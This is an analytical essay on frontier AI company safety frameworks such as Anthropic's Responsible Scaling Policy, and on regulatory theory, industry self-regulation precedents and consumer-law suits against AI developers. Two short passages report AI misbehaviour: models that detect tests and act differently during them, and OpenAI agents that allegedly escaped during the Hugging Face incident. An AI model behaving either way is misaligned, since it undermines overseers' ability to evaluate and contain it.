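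Under Anthropic's old policy, the company bore the burden of proof for biological weapons, since it had to apply its safeguards when in doubt. For a danger the company hadn't listed, anyone who was worried had to show that the risk was real.

### Risk management in the wrong order

Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in international and European bodies, set out the charge in detail in 2023. He had studied how dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, manage risk. In these industries, an operator first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and makes changes until the risk is within the limit. It keeps monitoring the risk and reports it to the people who bear it. An operator that can't show the risk is low enough has failed, even if nobody can show that the risk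 is high.

American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. The RSPs of 2023 named dangerous abilities and matching safeguards, but gave no such number for the risk that would remain once the safeguards were in place.

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model is stolen and used to cause a catastrophe. Experts put the yearly chance of theft at 5%, and the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe at 1%. The combined risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, so the company has to cut the chance of theft to 1% or not build the model. The risk limit determines how good the security must be. Anthropic instead chose a security level for ASL-3, and Campos thought it left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal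 the weights.

He also disliked the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", because it describes the scaling as responsible before readers have looked at the policy. Several experts had told him they estimated the catastrophic risk from ASL-3 systems at about 1%, and he suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. Anthropic has sold models under the ASL-3 standard since May 2025 without causing a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because even if the risk were 1%, there would be a 99% chance of no catastrophe.

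Campos proposed several changes:

- Companies should call the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments".
- Each document should begin by admitting that the company adopted it in the middle of a race, cannot show that it is sufficient, and does not think governments should adopt it as policy.
- Each should point to another document that describes rules which would be sufficient.
- Risk experts and forecasters should publish estimates of the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal an ASL-3 model, and of what would follow.

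Some of the changes Campos wanted have come about. The companies that signed at Seoul called their promises "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework", so the objection to the name now applies mainly to Anthropic. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky compares those recommendations to American drug regulation, because developers would have to make a case that the risks were low. That is close to the rule Campos wanted, although Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own. But when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, they still found no stated limit on the probability of disaster, which was the gap that mattered most to Campos.

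### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Campos's method depends on estimates that nobody can yet make well. In the example above, some experts might think a theft has a 0.01% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and others 10%. The combined risk could then range from 1 in 200,000, which is one-twentieth of the limit, to 1 in 200, which is fifty times the limit.

Campos pointed out that nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, when they had few accidents to learn from, and that they improved with practice. But he also treated uncertainty itself as a failure, so he would count such a wide range against the model. A developer could conclude from the same range that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. Better estimates would narrow the range, but they wouldn't settle whether the remaining uncertainty should count against the model.

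One defender of RSPs told critics in 2023 that they could not shift the burden of proof just by declaring it shifted, since governments and developers would act only if somebody convinced them. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't give a company the right to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

The dispute came back in 2026, after Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay on the rewrite, one reader complained that people had warned Anthropic about this. Another asked who had proposed clearer criteria at the time, and doubted that anyone had. The first replied that proposing them was "very much not my job", and that developers who couldn't explain why they wouldn't kill everyone should not build the technology. It is hard to blame Anthropic for writing an ambiguous test if nobody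 could have written a better one, but a company whose test gives no clear answer must still decide whether to continue scaling.

The little evidence on whether frameworks have made anyone more willing to accept scaling is mostly anecdotal. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes as calling the old RSP "obviously unworkable", recalls many conversations with people who thought it important to beat China to powerful AI. When he said that China would steal the model weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. He thinks some of them would have changed their strategy if they had known that no developer could prevent the theft without drastic measures. Anthropic's staff apparently believed the promise, so it could have made a race look safer without anyone lying.

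Another participant had discussed AI security with funders, think tanks and people in government, and had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's RSP. Habryka replied that he was thinking of safety researchers and leaders of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds AI safety work. So the effect may have been real but limited to a small, influential group.

### A pause now or a pause on conditions?

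Defenders of RSPs argued in 2023 that hardly anyone would agree to stop immediately, but that many people might agree to stop under stated conditions. Karnofsky made this case in *We're Not Ready* (2023), where he disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He estimated that if developers built advanced AI soon, there was a 10% to 90% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would run the world. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately stop improving AI's general abilities and stop expanding production of the chips used for large training runs. This pause, or a series of pauses separated by small advances, might last for decades.

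But he doubted that campaigning for such a pause would produce it. Campaigners might instead get a ban in only some countries, with researchers moving to others. Or they might get a temporary ban on large training runs that let companies keep improving their algorithms and building more chips, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, but one based on an executive order that the next president was likely to overturn would be bad. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which suggests that this worry was realistic.

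RSPs, by contrast, could appeal to people who thought the dangers were far off, people who expected to solve the problems in time, and people who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead. None of them would have to stop anything yet. Karnofsky accepted that governments might wrongly think RSPs were enough. He wanted advocates to say openly that RSPs were not enough, and he thought the law should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. He also disliked opposing an improvement just because people might think it solved the whole problem.

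A reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another reader expected that support to fall once people learned that a lasting pause would mean dismantling much of the chip industry.

Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's RSP, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into RSPs. Companies would first promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain abilities. Governments would then turn the promises into law, which he thought would be easy once 80% of an industry had committed to safety standards and the rest were moving ahead without them.

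Nobody yet knew how to test whether a model that might be capable of taking over was safe, so Hubinger wanted the rules to leave that test explicitly blank. Researchers would later fill in tests based on understanding a model's inner workings, and companies would have to stop scaling until their models could pass. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from the same year, was more critical of such gaps and called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

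Hubinger's best political argument also reveals a weakness in the plan. He noted that companies and governments give up possible future gains much more readily than gains they already have, so they will more easily promise a future pause. But by the time models that might have required a pause came close, those future gains had become present ones. Anthropic had a large business to lose and faced the kind of sacrifice that Hubinger had said companies resist. This was a predictable reason for it to drop the promise, though it also had others.

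### Where the movement's people and money went

Even if RSPs did no direct harm, people could have spent the time they put into them on other work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024), published after the Seoul summit, called RSPs a useful layer of defence but not worth "the majority of the AI safety movement's political energy". Companies had now promised most of what advocates of RSPs wanted, so further campaigning would achieve less. The Center preferred binding law, including duties on chip makers and cloud providers that would help governments see who was developing powerful AI. A reader objected that companies have little reason to meet campaigners' demands if campaigners immediately dismiss the result. This is a good reason to credit companies for the commitments they have made, but not to spend another year campaigning for the same commitments.

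In February 2026, in the discussion under Karnofsky's post, Habryka made the stronger claim that the push for conditional commitments was a huge waste of resources. He wrote that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow it down directly and asking for conditional commitments. He estimated that around 60% of the movement's talent and funding went into the second. Much of it went to METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, and into jobs at AI companies.

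METR's founder, Beth Barnes, replied that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant listed fourteen who had been part of the AI safety community for years. Barnes answered that several had been students, grant-makers or part-time contractors, but conceded that her original wording overstated the point. She also said that METR's main purpose was to find out how dangerous AI systems are and tell the world, and that this is useful whether or not companies make conditional commitments.

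Someone else in the discussion thought METR and Apollo had largely abandoned the conditional strategy at least a year earlier. METR cannot have abandoned it completely by then. In February 2025 its policy director, Chris Painter, was still describing in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) how his team helped set the thresholds that trigger security measures.

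Karnofsky disputed the claim more broadly. He said that interest in testing models was older than the idea of if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at almost every point. He also said that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka answered that almost half of the field's talent worked at Anthropic, where the RSP had guided most safety work. When Karnofsky rejected that too, Habryka lowered his estimate to probably 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic being due to the RSP.

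His larger claim is hard to sustain on the lower estimate. If half the field works at Anthropic and the RSP drives 20% of the work there, it accounts for 10% of the field. For conditional commitments to occupy a majority, they would also have had to occupy 80% of the people elsewhere. His complaint about priorities could still be right if the true share was much smaller, because a fifth of a small field is a lot of people to have working on a strategy that fails. But all of these shares are impressions, because nobody in the discussion had counted the whole field.

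### Which side was right?

Hubinger wrote in the same discussion that the step from RSPs to regulation was "now extremely unlikely to happen". Another participant rejected significant parts of Habryka's wider argument but told him that his view of RSPs had "aged better than mine".

Hubinger's statement needs qualification, because California's law already required frameworks when he made it. The missing step was a law that would stop a company from scaling until its model passed a test. By early 2025, a reader of his 2023 essay had noticed that the plan was faltering, when even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for ASL-4. The plan also assumed that careful testing could reliably measure a model's dangerous abilities, but Anthropic's inconclusive results on biological risk cast doubt on that.

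Habryka overstated the opposite case when he wrote that no company or country had signed up to if-then commitments. The companies at Seoul had made such commitments, and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards followed from one. But when he wrote, the commitments had not led to any known pause.

Karnofsky accepted that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes. But he thought the lack of support counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause, for which he had seen roughly no appetite. Habryka replied that he meant measures that would start slowing development right away, such as liability for harm or a halt to building data centers, rather than a sudden pause. He named California's SB 1047 as the measure that came closest to succeeding. But that bill is a poor example of a rival strategy, because it also built on the companies' promises to test their models.

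The two campaigns are also hard to compare if one had far more people and money. Weak support for direct limits may partly reflect how few people argued for them. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2023 that somebody should campaign for a pause, because the attempt would show whether the public could be mobilised.

He now thinks that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the later point that Anthropic's original RSP implied. He argues that a 2023 pause would have cost researchers the chance to learn from more capable models while hardly reducing the risk. In *We're Not Ready*, he had worried that even a modest increase in scale could produce a catastrophically dangerous model. The models that followed did not cause a catastrophe, so he has some reason to change his mind. But he is comparing the 2023 pause with a later one that Anthropic no longer promises to make.

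By December 2026, Hubinger's pessimism about regulation looked somewhat premature, because Amodei and some members of Congress wanted laws that could halt development. The alarm after the Hugging Face breach probably did more to build support for such laws than any threshold in a framework.

These proposals could give a conditional pause legal force, but that would not settle who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the government would have to find an imminent danger before it could make a company stop, whereas a law built on Campos's principles would require the company to show that the risk was acceptably low before it continued.

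## What do theories of self-regulation and other industries' records suggest?

Other industries had to decide who writes safety rules and who checks compliance long before AI developers did. Scholars of regulation distinguish four main arrangements, which differ in how much the state is involved.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
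| Pure self-regulation | The company or its trade association | Nobody outside the industry | At most the trade association |
| Meta-regulation | The company, on subjects the law lists | Nobody, though the state can review them | The state |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company | A public agency | The company first, then the state |
| Direct rules | The state | The state | The state |

Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes meta-regulation as an arrangement in which the government directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee how well they do it. Legislators might, for example, require every AI company to have a plan for preventing biological misuse. Under enforced self-regulation, an agency would also have to approve each plan. Under a direct rule, the state would decide which filters every company must install.

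### Companies as their own inspectors

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that arrangement after a research programme that included interviews with more than 200 senior executives. He had noticed that companies could inspect themselves much better than governments did. At one drug factory in Australia, the American parent company sent about three inspectors on unannounced visits twice a year, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A company could also slip a weak sample into its laboratory's work to test whether the staff caught it, but government inspectors had no legal power to plant such samples.

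But a company that can find its own violations may not want to. Braithwaite expected voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing, but to ignore most of the profitable ones. His scheme keeps the company's expertise and adds a reason to use it:

1. The government makes each company write rules that fit its own circumstances.
2. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax. Citizens' groups can comment first.
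3. The company sets up an independent group to inspect its own work.
4. If managers overrule this group, its director must tell the agency. Failing to do so is a crime.
5. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, and the state can prosecute breaches of the company's rules.

Under Braithwaite's scheme, Sam Altman could still overrule OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but the regulator would find out and could look more closely at a company that kept ignoring its safety staff.

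Braithwaite thought some rules should be non-negotiable. He thought the limit on coal dust in mines should be the same nationwide, and that any mine that could not meet it should close. The equivalent for AI might be a maximum level of risk that the legislature sets and no company's framework may exceed.

On this scale, a company framework with no law behind it and the White House accord are both pure self-regulation, although breaking the accord would be more embarrassing because six companies made it together in front of a president. The US state laws are meta-regulation. A state can penalise a developer for breaking rules the developer wrote, as in Braithwaite's scheme, but no agency has to approve those rules. The EU Code comes closest to enforced self-regulation, because companies send their frameworks to the AI Office and the European Commission can restrict a model. A company still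 does not have to wait for anyone to approve its framework.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator also has to decide what to do when a company does not comply. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend starting gently and becoming tougher only if the company resists. They draw the possible responses as a pyramid, with the most common at the bottom:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
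3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. A temporary shutdown or suspended licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The regulator moves up one level at a time and comes back down when the company cooperates. Starting with persuasion helps the regulator get information, because employees tell friendly inspectors things they would hide from hostile ones. In coal mines, safety managers sometimes took an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

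Persuasion works because of the harsher penalties at the upper levels. Suppose a company saves $1 million for every month it delays a safeguard. If the only penalty is a single fine of $3 million, any delay of more than three months is profitable. If the fine starts at $500,000 a month and doubles every month, the company loses money on each month of delay from the third onwards.

The middle levels matter too. A regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows that. A law that let the government halt AI development but provided no smaller penalties would have the same weakness. California's frontier AI law has the opposite problem, because it provides for fines but no harsher penalty comparable to suspending a licence.

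Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries. The state begins by allowing self-regulation. If companies abuse that freedom, it moves to enforced self-regulation, then to direct rules with punishment at officials' discretion, and finally to direct rules with automatic punishment. An industry that believes the state will escalate has a reason to discipline its own members. The White House accord had little threat of escalation behind it, because Trump opposed strong regulation.

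As evidence, Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulators. It identified a group of "benign big guns", regulators that had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. A regulator may leave its powers unused because companies fear it, or because it is too close to those companies to act.

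### When to require a plan

Even a regulator with strong powers has to choose what to require. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare three kinds of rules. Technology rules prescribe a method, such as installing a particular filter. Performance rules prescribe a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Management rules require the company to look for hazards and plan how to control them.

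Performance rules work best when the regulator can measure results cheaply, and technology rules when companies are similar and their methods change slowly. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense when neither is true, because the companies then know much more than the regulator about what would work.

Frontier AI seems to fit that description. Nobody can measure a small yearly chance of catastrophe the way they can measure smoke from a chimney, and a safeguard required by law this year might be obsolete the next. But some parts of the problem are easier to measure. A regulator could test how often attackers get past a company's biological filters and set a minimum standard for that alone. American food regulators combine the two approaches. They require meat processors to identify and control the points where contamination could occur, and they also test for salmonella.

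A law can require a company to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Suppose a study of possible safety improvements costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding one that would save the company $10 million. The expected gain is only $1 million, so the company would not pay for the study. But if the law requires the study and it finds the improvement, the company will adopt it without being required to. Massachusetts relied on this idea when it required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of the factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, although the 80% includes any factory that carried out just one cheap project.

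Suppose instead that the study finds a safeguard that would cost the company $20 million and save the public $100 million. The company won't adopt the safeguard unless the law requires it to. But if the law requires action only from companies that have made a plan, companies have a reason not to make one, or to hide what they found. Anthropic's staff felt a similar pressure when crossing a threshold could have forced the company to pause.

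Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the state usually has to require companies both to write plans and to follow them. It must also be able to judge the plans, or companies will write ones that keep their own costs low rather than serve the public. The US state laws require both steps, but a developer that promises little can comply easily.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no outside checks. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that, like this one, the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

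The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the practices, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

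*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme worked. The study used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release. They then compared each factory's emissions with that estimate and tracked how the difference changed over time.

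The companies that joined the programme were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and type of business. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so anyone looking only at members could have credited the programme with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

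The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is fairly weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not cover accidents or worker safety. But King and Lenox found no sign with either method that the programme had helped.

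King and Lenox suspect opportunism, since a poor performer can join to benefit from the other members' good reputation and then adopt the codes only on paper. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

The industry did change the programme. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme improve. If so, criticism from outsiders with good data helped bring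 about improvements that a decade of friendly pressure among members had not.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book about INPO, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include people from other companies' plants. It rates each plant and shows the results to the operators' chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings, so a poor one can cost the company money.

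A public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs these inspections, and Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Operators also had less reason to cut corners than most companies, because regulation limited competition between them.

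Rees's conclusion is harder to test than the one about Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO also never replaced direct regulation by the NRC, which licensed the plants, so its record doesn't prove that an industry can regulate itself without government oversight.

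### How frontier AI compares

The two industries differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No: up to 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 companies | Yes, with limited competition | Partly: about a dozen with frameworks, but in fierce competition |
| Shared fate after an accident | Partly: a shared reputation | Yes | Partly: the Hugging Face breach alarmed people about the whole industry, but rivals can gain when one company stops |
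| Inspection | Self-assessment | By peers, with the NRC able to follow up | Mostly self-reporting, with outside audits promised or not yet due |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Embarrassment, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | None within the industry; limited state fines and larger European ones |
| Credible public threat | Weak | Strong: the NRC could close a plant | Stronger in Europe than in the United States |

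Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry in having few companies, but it resembles Responsible Care in most other respects. We can't tell from two cases which of the five conditions matters most, because INPO had all of them. But King, drawing on wider research on self-regulation, similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial checks also appear to be necessary.

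Inspection and sanctions are also the easiest conditions to change. The signatories of the White House accord could let one organisation inspect them all, publish comparable ratings and report serious failures to a regulator. Currently, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

Shared fate is harder to create, and it can push companies in the wrong direction. The chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could improve with advertising as well as with cleaner factories. Nuclear operators had a stronger reason to improve the plants themselves, because another serious accident could have closed them all. Three Mile Island had also frightened the country without causing any immediate deaths, and the nuclear industry survived it. AI companies cannot count on their first major accident being so mild.

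### When a weak rule backfires

Placing a legal duty on the wrong company can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for settings such as hospitals. The developer works on safety first, the specialist can then do more, and the two share the revenue.

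Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in $4 million, which the companies split equally. A company's cost rises with the square of the points it adds, so adding one point costs $1 million and adding two costs $4 million.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
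| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $0.36 million |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36 million | $3.36 million |

Without a rule, the developer does some safety work because otherwise it would share the revenue from a much less safe product. If the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 1.8 whatever the developer does, the developer can stop working on safety and leave the specialist with the cost, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

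The joint rule works as a commitment device, binding both companies to additional safety work that they would like to do together but would not do separately. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so each does too little. Under the joint rule, each spends $440,000 more and receives $800,000 more.

The full model also includes the system's performance and lets the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules that apply only to specialists can still backfire if, without regulation, the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit.

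The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and strictly punish any shortfall, and that a safer product earns more. The second assumption is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic tool but much less so for catastrophic risks, because most of the victims would not be customers. Developers might then need a rule even more but be less likely to profit from it. The state frontier laws also put duties on the developers themselves, so the model is a better argument against regulating only the businesses that adapt AI models than against those laws.

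### Could a regulator judge the plans?

Approving frameworks would not take a large staff. Braithwaite found that when American coal companies had to submit safety plans, officials could review most in a couple of working days, though an unusual plan could take up to thirty. If each review took thirty days, the four revisions Anthropic made to its RSP between April and July 2026 would have kept between one and two officials busy. Even if twelve companies revised their frameworks that often, fewer than twenty officials could handle the work.

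Officials who could tell whether a framework was any good would be much harder to find. Braithwaite expected companies to get provisions past regulators who did not understand them, because company lawyers would study the text more closely than any government employee. He admitted he had no satisfactory answer, except that companies find ways around every kind of law.

Regulators have lacked the necessary expertise even with much simpler technology. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government report on meat plants, where federal inspectors were already present in every plant but typically knew too little about microbes to evaluate the companies' plans. An AI regulator would have to judge whether a company's tests could detect a dangerous ability that the company itself does not fully understand.

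Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the problem grows as AI systems become more capable. A court could check a simple program that predicts reoffending if the company disclosed how it worked. Some recent models can detect tests and behave differently during them, so even full access may not reveal how they behave in ordinary use. Rost compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments as the most weakly designed. The ratings are one person's, and Rost concedes that the sample can't separate the effects of capable AI from those of weak institutions.

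A regulator's ignorance is a stronger argument against detailed direct rules, which officials would have to write, than for pure self-regulation. It is not a good argument for the latter because the company's incentives are the same whether or not the regulator understands its models. The regulator's ignorance also suggests that it should begin with facts it can establish, such as whether a promised test took place, whether managers overruled the safety staff, and whether the public report matches the internal one. If it approved a threshold it could not evaluate, the company could tell critics that the government had judged the threshold safe.

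## Can existing law hold a company to its own framework?

No American agency has to approve a framework, but existing laws punish companies that mislead their customers or investors. A court can apply those laws by comparing what the company said with what it did, without deciding whether a threshold is safe.

Suppose a company's framework says it will not release any model that could help make a biological weapon unless the model has a filter that outside testers have tried and failed to break. The company then releases such a model without the filter. The promise might still be on its website, or the company might have replaced it a week earlier with a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

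| Route | Who can sue | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them | Orders to change conduct, refunds, fines under state law |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | A false statement that matters to investors, and often intent or recklessness | Damages for investors, fines |
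| Corporate law | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors who acted in bad faith | Money for the company, sometimes governance reforms |

### Consumer law

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, deception has three elements. A company must make a claim or leave something out in a way that is likely to mislead consumers, the consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the claim or omission must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

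State laws are similar. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a test that covers any statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer "to the consumer's detriment".

Suppose a hospital bought a year's subscription after a salesperson sent it the framework containing the promise about X. If the company released the model while the promise still stood, the first two elements would be fairly easy to show. Materiality would be harder, because the company could argue that a hospital chooses a model for its accuracy and privacy, and that a filter against biological weapons protects the public rather than the customer.

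That argument might not succeed. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, even though they were about workers rather than shoes. Customers can care how a company treats other people. But most individual users have never read a framework, so a case would be much stronger if the company had used the promise in its marketing.

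If the company revised its promise before departing from it, it told new customers nothing false. The hospital has a better claim because it signed up under the old promise. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold educational products, with an unfair practice for changing its privacy policy and then renting out personal data it had collected under the old one. The hospital's position differs, though, because it can choose another supplier when its subscription ends, while Gateway's customers could not take their data back. The company would be in more trouble if its salespeople kept sending out the old framework or if it announced the change as only a clarification.

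The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally seeks an order, and can then ask for penalties if the company breaches it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A seven-year gap is long for a field that changes as fast as AI, but an order requiring a particular safeguard would be firmer than the original promise, because the company could not revise it alone.

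States can seek fines immediately. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The maximum total depends on how a court counts violations, and could range from $10,000 for a single misleading web page to $10 billion if each of a million subscribers counted as a separate violation.

### The FTC investigation

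On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The Indian Express reported that the agency would examine whether the companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and that it had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July.

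On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It asked for documents about security incidents and privacy policies, and for marketing materials, which could show whether either company used its framework to win customers. The FTC has also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. By early December it had apparently not accused either company of breaking the law.

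The White House accord could give the FTC more promises to enforce. The Cato Institute argues that because the companies made their commitments publicly, the agency could punish those that don't keep them. The FTC could easily act against a company that promised to hire an outside auditor and never did. But Cato asks who would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust", as the accord requires. The FTC would have to show that reasonable people understood the word to require something the company had not done.

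Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC chooses to act. President Trump and people close to his administration have cited the FTC and the Justice Department as a reason not to write new rules. But if the FTC decides not to sue, nobody else can enforce the federal deception law, because that law gives private citizens no right to sue.

### Do the states' lawsuits rely on a framework?

States have moved faster, and at least eleven have sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026. On 3 August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack, accusing OpenAI of running an experimental model without reasonable controls. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Texas has sued too, as reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims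 and alleged harm to minors*, and California followed on 16 November.

Most of the allegations in the October suits concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable people. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the claim as being that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed users to serious risks. The states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. That claim is closer to what a safety framework covers, but the press accounts of the suits don't mention any promise made in one.

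Florida's complaint cites GPT-4o's one-week safety tests and alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. It adds that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors. But Florida doesn't include the framework among the statements it calls deceptive. Those include OpenAI's claims that safety is core to its mission and that ChatGPT goes through adequate testing.

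Florida has based its deception claim on OpenAI's vaguer statements and used the more specific statement in the company's framework as background. One possible reason is that ordinary users saw the advertising and not the framework. Another is that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk, so Florida would have had to show that a requirement for high-risk systems applied to the model.

California's case also rests on OpenAI's broader assurances. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, even as it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. This is a fairly specific claim about OpenAI's conduct at the time, so a court can check it against the company's records. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major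 developer has identified.

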